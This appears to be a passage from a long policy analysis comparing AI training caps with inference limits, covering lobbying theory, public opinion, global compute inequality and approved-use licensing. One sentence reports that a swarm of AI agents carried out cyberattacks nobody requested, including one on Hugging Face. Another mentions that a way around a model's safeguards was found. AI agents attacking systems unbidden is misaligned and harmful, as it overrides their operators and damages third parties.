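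Paul Pierson studied the same problem in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), which compares Ronald Reagan's attempts to shrink welfare spending with Margaret Thatcher's. In May 1981 Reagan proposed cutting Social Security for early retirees at very short notice, and the Senate passed a resolution against the idea 96 to 0. Thatcher's government had more success with Britain's basic state pension. The pension had risen each year with prices or wages, whichever grew faster, but from 1980 the government linked it to prices alone. Pensioners could still buy as much as before, but the pension fell further behind wages almost every year.

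Like Thatcher's rule, a training cap causes no loss on the first day and a larger loss each year. Reagan's proposal is closer to a sudden cut in inference. But an inference ceiling at or above today's use would also resemble Thatcher's rule, at least at first. So Pierson's history suggests that the suddenness and visibility of a limit matter more than whether it applies to training or inference. Training caps have a political advantage because they are gradual by nature, and an inference limit would have to be designed to be gradual.

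Pierson found that governments make cuts easier to pass by hiding them, dividing the people who lose, or compensating them. A government could hide an inference limit by restricting chip production instead of chip use. It could divide the people who lose by exempting hospitals. Compensation is easier under a training cap, because the freed chips could serve customers. The AI Futures Project, for example, suggests a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their compute for inference.

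### Why a training cap might face the stronger lobby

The economist Mancur Olson gave the main reason to expect more resistance to training caps instead in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A successful campaign against a law helps everyone the law hurts, even those who did nothing, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose an inference limit costs 100 million users $100 each, or $10 billion in total. If writing to a legislator raised the chance of repeal by one in a million, which is optimistic, the letter would be worth a hundredth of a cent to the user who wrote it. Now suppose a training cap costs five developers $1 billion each. If one of them spends $5 million on lobbyists and raises the chance of repeal by one percentage point, it gets back $10 million on average. The developers would therefore fight harder than the users, even though their total loss is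 half as large.

This is a serious objection, but it leaves out that an inference limit also hurts the developers. They earn revenue by selling inference, so a limit on external inference immediately reduces their sales. It also hurts their largest customers, who are few enough to organise. Global Times reported in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which many start-ups use because they are cheap. The newspaper belongs to China's Communist Party and has an obvious interest in this story. If the number is right, though, business users organised quickly to keep models they already had.

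A training cap might even suit the developers if it bound all of them. Each spends heavily on research partly because its rivals do. If nobody could train a larger model, each company could cut some of this spending without losing customers. A company has most reason to fear slowing down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, both compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Chip makers are different because either kind of limit could reduce their sales.

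Scattered users can sometimes exert political pressure too. Olson explained that many large lobbies began as organisations that people joined for some other benefit, and doctors and programmers already belong to such organisations. A company can also reach all its users at once through its product. In March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, the app urged users to phone their representatives. The calls flooded congressional offices, but the House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65 a few days later. In January 2025 the app went offline for about half a day and showed users a notice that blamed the law. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020, took office the next day and suspended enforcement for 75 days. He had other reasons to spare the app, so the shutdown may not have been decisive.

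Olson's prediction should hold best while officials are drafting a rule, when few users are paying attention and the details determine which companies suffer. It should also hold if each user loses only a little or can't tell that a law is responsible. Loss aversion should matter more once a limit takes effect, especially if many people lose something on the same day and know why. An inference limit might therefore be easier to pass than to keep, as the TikTok ban was. A training cap would be harder to pass than to keep, because companies and investors see what it will cost them, while voters would have little reason to demand its repeal.

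### When users lost a model

The best-known protest over a withdrawn model followed a company's decision, not a government's. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users complained on Reddit and other sites. Some had built their work around the old model, and others missed its warmer manner or thought of it as a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the sudden removal a mistake.

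These users hadn't lost any computing power, and OpenAI had given them a newer model that did better on most tests. They still felt the company had taken something from them, as loss aversion predicts. They organised within hours despite being scattered, presumably because posting a complaint takes almost no effort and they all used the same few websites. But many of them were attached to one model's personality, so the episode doesn't show how people would react to a smaller allowance of a model they merely find useful. A company that sells subscriptions also has more reason than a government to give in to customers within a day.

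OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested and signed petitions again, but OpenAI went ahead. Most people had already moved to newer models, so few had anything to lose. The difference between the two outcomes fits Pierson's account of gradual cuts and suggests that an inference limit would be easier to impose on a model that most users had already abandoned.

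Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on 12 June 2026 and had to disable both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The government gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the weaknesses this exposed were minor.

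Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The Polish magazine PCFormat reported criticism from large technology companies and experts' doubts about the order's legal basis in *To przesadna reakcja rządu* ("This is an overreaction by the government"). The loudest opposition seems to have come from companies, as Olson would expect. It isn't clear that the criticism ended the ban, because Anthropic had also given officials a reason to lift it. The company added a new filter to block attempts to exploit the model, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

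This was a mild test of public anger, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect. We would have learned much more about how voters react to losing AI they rely on if every Claude model had been unavailable for 19 days.

### What the polls ask

Americans use AI widely, but most think it is developing too fast. Labow (2026) (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, conducted between 24 and 28 September. In the survey, 64% said AI is developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly, so a politician from either party could support slower development without offending most of their own voters.

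But the question doesn't mention any downside. Someone can agree that AI is moving too fast and still object to a law that makes their own subscription worse. Labow's summary includes no question about limiting use. The closest one I know of is from the Pew Research Center, which asked Americans in 2025 what role AI should play in various activities.

About three quarters of respondents wanted AI to have no part in advising people about their faith, and two thirds wanted it to have no part in judging whether two people could fall in love. Most accepted a role for it in forecasting the weather and developing medicines. People are evidently willing to restrict uses they dislike, but that is weak evidence about whether they would accept less of the uses they value.

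Public support for a restriction on use may fall as the restriction becomes more concrete. Pew found that support for a TikTok ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, after Congress had passed the law. Support for slowing AI could fall in the same way if people learned that it would limit their own use, though opinion on TikTok may have changed for other reasons.

Loss aversion can also create support for inference limits, because people don't want to lose the jobs they already have. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to protect workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose greatest worry about AI is losing work to self-driving trucks. If existing models can already replace a worker,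 a rule against using them for that job would protect the worker in a way that a training cap would not. Theusch might well prefer a limit on what AI can be used for to a cap on training. The firms that wanted to use self-driving trucks would then be the ones complaining of a loss.

Public opinion could also shift quickly after a disaster. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If a model already in wide use caused many deaths, voters would weigh a restriction against the risk of another disaster, and might accept rationing they would refuse today.

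### The slowdown debate of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, publicly asked for slower AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

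The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. None of the three steps, as he outlines them, would reduce anyone's use of a model already on sale.

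In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does propose a limit on inference, but one that would largely spare customers. He calls for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI's improvement of itself. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, according to the proposal as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A hospital could use the model in the meantime if the company had released it. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that a government could slow development somewhat by limiting inference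 without taking anything from the public.

Rival companies responded warmly. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman agreeing that the industry needs to slow down and promising to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Martin reports that Google's leaders also agreed within a day. These responses count against the prediction that a few rich firms would fight a limit on new models. However, the companies had agreed only to the idea of slowing down, not to a specific cap. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry hadn't settled whether pacing should restrict what models can do, how much compute goes to research, or how companies divide their resources between current and new models. A numerical limit might have quickly divided the companies.

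Critics thought the companies had selfish reasons to agree. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that companies wanted rules to protect themselves from competitors. If Sacks is right, Olson's theory explains the companies' support quite well, since a small group can organise to obtain a rule as easily as to stop one. Investors could expect no such advantage, and AI shares fell that week.

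The strongest political opposition came from Trump. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he dismissed the need for controls beyond a strong and smart president and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience over speaker that Amodei's essay wouldn't stop American progress. Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. The White House shifted slightly afterwards. Amodei's November essay welcomes a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that recommends steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

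China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering". Amodei had also argued for keeping advanced chips from China, so Chinese commentators had good reason to suspect that the slowdown was meant to preserve an American lead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University said expensive audits and safety tests would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. Singer thinks China's position may change if its own companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their models.

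These objections are about national rivalry and the companies' motives. Hardly any are about people losing a service, as expected for a proposal that leaves existing models running. But the objections also show that sparing users isn't enough to get a slowdown adopted, even when most of the public thinks AI is moving too fast. An inference limit would face the same rivalry between governments, since armies and businesses benefit from running models, and it would also anger users.

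### Why people oppose data centres

Many Americans already support blocking new data centres, which restricts the supply of inference. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres played a prominent part in major races before the November midterm elections. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns against data centres, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The chips in these buildings would have served customers as well as trained models, so the opposition suggests that voters will not always defend their access to inference.

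Loss aversion explains much of the local opposition to new data centers. Residents near a proposed site fear higher electricity bills, noise and pressure on their water supply, all of which would make their lives worse than they are now. The inference the data center would provide doesn't exist yet, and nobody knows who would use it. Refusing a permit therefore withholds a future benefit, as a training cap does, and leaves existing chatbots running. Olson's theory of collective action also fits, because the residents are few, live close together and each have a lot at stake, while the future users are scattered across the world.

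If enough towns refused permits, people who already use AI would eventually face higher prices or tighter quotas. But a programmer whose quota ran out early would probably blame the AI company, not the county board that had rejected a building two years earlier. Refusing permits would therefore let a government limit inference with much less blame than rationing would.

Blocking new data centres would also be a crude way to slow AI. A company short of chips could cut its customers' quotas and keep its research going, so the public would lose present benefits without much delay to new models. Most opponents of a local data centre may not want less AI, and some might drop their objections if the developer paid for its own power supply or built in an empty desert. The campaigns have mostly been about data centres that don't exist yet. Closing one that already serves millions of people would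 be a better test of whether voters accept limits on inference.

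## How the burden falls on different countries

A training cap directly stops only developers who would otherwise have trained above it, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. Poleg, using Epoch AI's data on notable models, found in August 2026 that these two countries account for almost all the compute used to train frontier models. An inference limit applies wherever people use AI, so it could affect a bank in Lagos that trains no frontier models but may well use a chatbot to answer its customers.

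Nigeria's initial loss from an inference limit would depend on how much AI it already uses. In a country with few users, an inference limit mostly withholds future benefits, as a training cap does. The difference between the two limits is therefore largest in the countries that use AI most.

### Where the chips are and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Dividing these shares by population shows how uneven this is:

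| Place | Share of the world's people | Share of AI compute | Compute per head (world average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 72% | 17 |
| China | 17% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Everywhere else | 79% | 18% | 0.2 |

These figures show which governments could switch the chips off, but not who benefits from them, because chips in one country can serve users in another. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

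Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu mapped the part of this compute that anyone can rent from a public cloud. They found it in only 33 countries, nine of which had chips suited to inference but not to training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that 26 of the 132 hubs they counted were in the United States, but American companies ran 87. American companies therefore ran at least 61 hubs in other countries, where they might have to obey both the host government and their own. The study leaves out private and government clusters, so some countries have more compute than it suggests.

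AI use is spread much more evenly across countries than the chips are. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, based on data from the company's own software. A Chinese summary of the next edition, 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026) ("Microsoft report"), puts the share in the second quarter of 2026 at 28.8% in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and 16.2% in the Global South.

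Microsoft describes a widening divide, and the gap between the shares of working-age people who use AI in the North and the South grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But the ratio of the two shares barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78, so the number of users is growing about as fast in the South as in the North. Microsoft's figures also imply that about four fifths of the world's working-age people, and about two thirds of its AI users, live in the South. If an inference limit hurt every user equally, most of the people it hurt would be in the South.

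Some of the countries where AI use is most common are rich but train few or no frontier models. In Singapore 64.3% of working-age people use AI, and in Ireland, France and Norway nearly half do. The United States ranks 21st at 33.0%. A training cap would stop very little work in Singapore, but an inference limit would affect most of its workforce.

Microsoft's measure counts anyone who has used AI at all, so it hides differences in how much people use it. Anthropic's *Economic Index* compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age people. In 2025, the first share was 4.6 times the second in Singapore, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. Income explains much of this. Anthropic found that 1% more GDP per head goes with 0.7% more use per head, so a country with ten times the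 GDP per head uses about five times as much per head. By February 2026, the 20 heaviest-using countries accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in an earlier sample, and Anthropic (2026) concludes that low-use countries fell slightly further behind. These figures cover a single company, whose customers write an unusual amount of software.

In the poorest places, a lack of electricity and internet access, rather than a shortage of chips, holds back AI use. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed for AI, such as electricity and a connection. An inference limit would take nothing from these people now, and a generous allowance would help them little until they were online.

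### Dividing a fixed amount of inference

Suppose a treaty caps the world's inference at today's total, say 100 units a year. Country A has 10% of the world's people and uses 80 units. Country B, which stands for everyone else, has 90% of the people and uses 20. The treaty could base allowances on past use (grandfathering), give every person an equal share, or set allowances somewhere between the two.

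| Rule | A's allowance | B's allowance | A's use per head, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 80 | 20 | 36 |
| Halfway between the two | 45 | 55 | 7.4 |
| Equal shares per head | 10 | 90 | 1 |

Under grandfathering, which sets each country's limit at its current use, neither country would have to cut back on the first day. But it would fix A's use per head at 36 times B's, and after that a new clinic in Nairobi could use AI only if somebody else in B used less. B's government would refuse, at least if it expected use to grow.

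Equal shares would cut A's use by 87.5%. If the value of inference rises with the square root of its amount, as in the earlier formula, A would lose 65% of the benefit. A would refuse, and since it has most of the chips, nobody could easily force it to accept. B couldn't immediately use its 90 units, which is 4.5 times what it uses now. If B stayed at 20 units for the first year, world inference would fall from 100 units to 30. A government that mainly wanted to slow AI might welcome the drop, but nobody in B would have benefited from the 70 unused units.

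Trade in allowances would solve this problem. A could buy the 70 units that B didn't need, and both countries could keep using as much inference as before. Spare allowances would be cheap at first, because a ceiling equal to today's use leaves nobody short, so B would earn little. The price would rise as demand grew. Suppose it eventually reached $1 billion a unit, and at that price A wanted 70 units and B wanted 30. Under equal shares, A would pay B $60 billion a year for 60 units. Under grandfathering, B would pay A $10 billion a year for ten. Each country would use the same amount of inference under either rule, but B would be $70 billion a year better off under equal shares.

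Trading allowances makes equal shares much less destructive for A, though perhaps no easier to accept, because A's voters would have to pay foreign governments for something they now get without paying them. Trade also might not help B's clinics, because B's government could sell its whole allowance and spend the money on something else.

Climate negotiators have had a similar argument for decades. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set rich countries' emission limits mostly as percentages of their 1990 emissions, a form of grandfathering, and set no limits for developing countries. A few months before the final negotiations, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions but not poorer ones', and the United States never ratified the protocol. An inference treaty could move gradually from grandfathering to equal shares, and A would lose 3.5 units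 a year if the change took 20 years. The treaty could also give poorer countries a grace period before any limit applied. But the Senate vote suggests that even a gradual version would face opposition in the United States.

The closest thing to national allowances for AI so far was an American rule of January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that it capped imports of advanced chips for each country in a middle tier that ranged "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". The basic cap was about 50,000 H100s per country over three years, whatever the country's size, though some companies could get licences to import more. This cap allowed one chip for every 180 people in Switzerland and one for every 29,000 in India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. The cap covered chips for both training and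 inference, so a country that only wanted to run existing models would have faced the same limit as one that wanted to build new ones.

A treaty would also have to specify which country's limit each answer counts towards. If a nurse in Kenya sends a question to a data centre in Virginia, the treaty could count the answer towards the limit for Kenya, where the user is, or for the United States, where the chips are. Counting by user would require companies to record where every customer lives. Inspectors could more easily count by chip, but foreign customers would then use up part of the American allowance, and American companies would have a reason to drop them first.

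### Countries that rent their inference

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing tokens, uses the Oxford researchers' terms "Compute North" for countries with first access to AI chips and legal authority over them, and "Compute South" for countries that have to rent them. A binding limit on inference would raise rental prices. A $20 monthly subscription already costs about a tenth of Kenya's monthly GDP per head, compared with 0.3% in the United States, so the same price rise would drive away many more Kenyans than Americans. Clinics might keep their access because advice like Penda's is cheap, but students and small firms would find it harder to keep theirs.

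Renters also risk losing access completely. If Anthropic had been better at checking its users' identities, it could have obeyed the June order on Claude Fable 5 by cutting off only foreigners. In a long shortage, governments might openly order companies to cut off foreigners. India, the world's largest vaccine maker, stopped most exports of Covid vaccines for several months in 2021 because its own people needed them, and African countries that had relied on Indian doses had to wait.

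NZ Herald reports that countries with little AI compute are running into limits in scientific research, struggling to develop young companies and losing talented people. It also reports that officials are alarmed at how much they rely on foreign companies and governments. Lehdonvirta compares countries that control compute to oil producers. The comparison fits an inference limit especially well, because a country that runs out of inference feels the shortage at once, as it would with oil.

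Open-weight models offer some protection, because a foreign supplier can't withdraw a model that a hospital has already downloaded. But the hospital still needs chips. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters in total, of which it uses 32 billion for each token, and all of them have to be in memory. In compressed form they fit on a server with eight H100s. By Scher and colleagues' estimate of $500,000 for 16 H100s, those chips would cost about $250,000. Even at only 2% of their rated speed, they could produce

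8 × 10^15 × 0.02 ÷ (6.4 × 10^10) = 2,500

tokens a second. At the generous 10,000 tokens per consultation assumed earlier, this is enough for 21,600 consultations a day. If each of Kenya's roughly 56 million people saw a clinician once a year, all during an eight-hour working day, 22 such servers would be enough, and their chips would cost about $5.5 million. Each server would also be small enough to escape MIRI's monitoring if the hospitals kept them apart.

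So for basic medical advice, a country can protect itself quite cheaply from foreign rationing, as long as it can buy the chips and the treaty doesn't limit how it uses them. Heavier use would take more servers, since each of these could supply only about 200 people who used AI as much as Meta's employees do. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries gain most from "small AI", meaning cheap models for specific tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. If that is right, these countries could get much of the benefit with relatively few chips, and would be harmed mainly by limits that also applied to small servers.

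### Ord on the end of equal access

Until recently, AI companies had a commercial reason to give rich and poor users much the same product. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord borrows Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a man living on the street drink the same Coke. Pre-training made AI somewhat like this, because the developer paid for an improvement once and could offer it to everybody at little extra cost. With inference scaling, someone has to pay for the improvement each time it is used. OpenAI had begun charging ten times as much for a tier that used more inference, and Ord concludes that the era of similar service for all users "is over".

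This changes what the 36-fold gap in the example means. People in A could ask 36 times as many questions as people in B, or they could ask the same number and let the model work 36 times as long on each. By Ord's rule of thumb for comparing inference with pre-training, the longer work would be like using a model trained with

36^0.7 ≈ 12

times as much compute. The true advantage would probably be smaller on most tasks, but grandfathering would still give B worse answers as well as fewer.

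Inference scaling also reduces the value of open-weight models to poorer countries. Ord points out that if running a model accounts for most of its cost, getting the weights for free saves users relatively little. A laboratory in Lagos could download the same AI model for mathematics as one in Boston but be unable to afford the hours of computation needed to make it useful.

A training cap could increase this inequality. Developers who couldn't sell a better model would have more reason to sell longer reasoning on the old one, which only some customers could afford. A per-request limit on everyone's inference would reduce the inequality, though mostly by taking the better service away from people who now have it. Someone who cares about equal access might therefore prefer such a limit to a training cap, even though the training cap takes less from present users.

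### Whether late starters could catch up

A training cap that binds only two countries today might bind others later. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) asks whether Brazil and Mexico could train their own model, of about the same size as DeepSeek's, on ten trillion tokens. It finds the project technically and economically viable, especially if they let the training run for 150 days instead of 90, which takes fewer chips. DeepSeek's model has 37 billion active parameters, so the run would take

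6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

more than twice what MIRI would allow. At 40% of their rated speed, about 700 H100s could finish it in 90 days, and at the price above they would cost $22 million. Brazil could afford this easily. As with the smaller, cheaper model discussed earlier, only MIRI's cap is low enough to forbid it.

Such a cap would leave the United States and China with models that no other country could legally match. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and promised the others access to civilian nuclear technology. Most countries joined, but India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it and later built a bomb.

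Late starters might have less to catch up on in AI, as long as the leaders let others download good models. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found that Chinese open-weight models released in the summer, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American ones and cost much less to run. If a cap took effect now, Brazil could start from one of these instead of from nothing. But it would still depend on Chinese companies' choices about what to include and how the model should behave, and it couldn't count on anyone releasing the next one.

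MIRI's cap on training probably wouldn't stop developers from improving AI in languages with little digital text. That matters because language seems to affect how much people use AI. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak such languages, even after allowing for income and internet access. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the half-year when OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. Speakers of Chichewa, Malawi's main language, may still be waiting for a comparable improvement. Under the cap, a developer could train an existing 100-billion-parameter model on 17 billion tokens without inspectors, which is almost certainly more Chichewa text than exists online. Collecting and writing enough Chichewa text would be harder than staying under the cap.

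Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest offering countries, including late starters, security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses in return for joining. They would also use sanctions where necessary and export controls on chips, aimed mainly at countries that stay out. They need wide membership because they estimate that China would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years if both paused. This gives a country like Brazil or India some power to demand better terms.

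But the offer would be hard to keep. The treaty's council could limit chip production to little more than what is needed to replace old chips. Much of the infrastructure for new members would then have to come from the existing stock, most of which is in the United States, and American customers would have to give up inference so that Brazilians could have more. A training treaty of this kind would therefore lead to much the same dispute over allowances as an inference limit.

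### What developing countries have asked for

Governments of developing countries have said a lot about access to AI and very little about limits on it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. That April, about 50 African governments endorsed a declaration in Kigali that called for a $60 billion African AI fund. In July, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, defended every country's right to benefit from AI and to develop its own. The final declaration of the next summit, which India hosted in February 2026, included a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI resources.

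A United Nations panel has since raised the same concern, warning that the rapid spread of AI may worsen inequality between countries (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). None of these governments seems to have taken a public position on an inference limit, probably because nobody has formally proposed one to them. Such a limit would conflict with nearly everything they have asked for, unless it left them a lot of room to grow.

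China, which presents itself as a developing country, has come closest to answering the question about limits. Qi reports that its foreign ministry responded to the September slowdown debate by urging all countries to promote "open and inclusive development of AI". China has its own reasons for this position, since its companies use cheap open-weight models to compete for customers and American export controls restrict its supply of chips. But a Brazilian or Indian minister could make the same argument against a training cap without having any of those interests.

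Several of these governments are also paying for their own compute. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that India subsidises AI infrastructure and Brazil has pledged $4 billion, while a private $500 million project to build five data centres in Africa would meet only a fraction of the demand there. An inference limit based on past use would waste most of this money, because the new data centres would have no inference allowance. Under a training cap, they could still serve local users, and if the cap was 10^25 FLOP or higher, they could also train a national model of the size Brazil and Mexico could afford.

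## Reserving limited inference for approved uses

If a treaty gives a country a limited allowance of inference, someone has to decide what people may use it for. An approved-use scheme reserves the allowance for listed purposes or licensed users, so that businesses can't outbid clinics, which need very little inference.

No country seems to have tried reserving limited AI inference for approved uses, and treaty drafters have hardly described such a scheme. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only Miotti's and Aguirre's would license developers or users, and none of the policies Koopmanschap and Barten catalogued would reserve compute for particular purposes. The nearest working examples are the programmes through which AI companies give vetted customers access to their most dangerous models, and three older treaties on chemical weapons, ozone-destroying gases and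 opioids.

### From the list to the refused request

Suppose a legislature reserves inference for medicine, science and emergency services. An agency would then have to turn those categories into a list of uses that companies can apply. A doctor's question about a drug dose surely counts as medicine, but the agency would also have to rule on a hospital's billing software, a patient asking about a rash at home, and an advertisement for a cosmetic clinic. Each ruling would be worth money to somebody, so lobbyists would try to influence it.

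The agency would next license organisations, as governments license pharmacies. A licensed hospital would label each request with a purpose from the list. The AI company would use a classifier, a smaller AI system, to estimate whether the request matches its label, and would then answer or refuse. Companies already have the technology for this. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 model, though they are used to detect danger and don't assess whether a request is worthwhile. Inspectors would later sample the company's records and suspend users who had lied. Anyone refused could appeal, and a firm with an unlisted use could ask the agency to add it.

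Approving purposes comes closest to the scheme's aim, but a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question. Officials might therefore prefer to approve users, since they can investigate a hospital once and then mostly trust it. Licensing is possible on a large scale. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, has roughly two million registrations for doctors, pharmacies and others who handle controlled drugs. But hospital staff could use their access for unapproved purposes, such as planning holidays, and an unlicensed inventor with an excellent idea would have no access.

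Approving whole models works well if a model can do only one thing. A government could let anyone run a tumour classifier, which can't be used to write advertisements. GPT-4o advised the Penda clinicians in Nairobi, but it can also write advertisements, so approving the model for medicine would approve it for every other use too.

For clinics, it may be best to approve a finished product. Clinicians can't use Penda's tool as a general chatbot, so an official who has inspected the software knows fairly well what all its requests are for. This approach would protect much of medicine with very little monitoring, but it suits scientists less well because they often need to ask new questions in their own words.

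Any list of approved uses is likely to omit new ones. An official who wrote a list in 2021 would probably not have thought of agents that prove theorems. Under an ordinary ceiling, a mathematician with an unusual idea can buy some inference and test it, but under a list they need approval before they have any results to show. The agency could set aside a tenth of the allowance for unlisted uses and distribute it by lottery, but it would have to stop big firms from entering many times.

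### How AI companies select their users

In April 2026 Anthropic held its Claude Mythos Preview model back from general sale because it could exploit software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair important software first. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time the programme expanded.

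A second programme now covers many more people. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access in October, each of which includes Mythos models. The conditions, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, amount to a small approved-use scheme:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
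| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Break-in tests of power grids, flight systems and the like | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A small testing firm without the usual credentials must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent work. Approval covers a firm's own systems. The firm needs separate approval for each service it offers customers, and it can't yet get approval for a product that lets customers write their own prompts. Reviews for the Red Team tier are running late because of high demand. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier.

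OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier relaxes the safeguards on several general models for defensive work. Its Red tier, for organisations, adds models specialised in cybersecurity. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which probably favours large and well-known firms.

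These programmes show that a company can license users, match them to permitted work and decide simple cases within days. But their purpose is to restrict dangerous capabilities to people the company trusts, not to save compute, so they don't show that anyone can ration compute this way. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, its publicly available twin with stronger safeguards. An approved security firm can run Mythos as much as it can afford to, and everybody else can use other models for almost any purpose.

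Refusals do less harm now than they would under a legal limit on total inference. When Fable's classifiers block a request, a less capable Anthropic model can often answer it. Under a limit, that model would also use up some of the allowance, so a refused user might get no answer.

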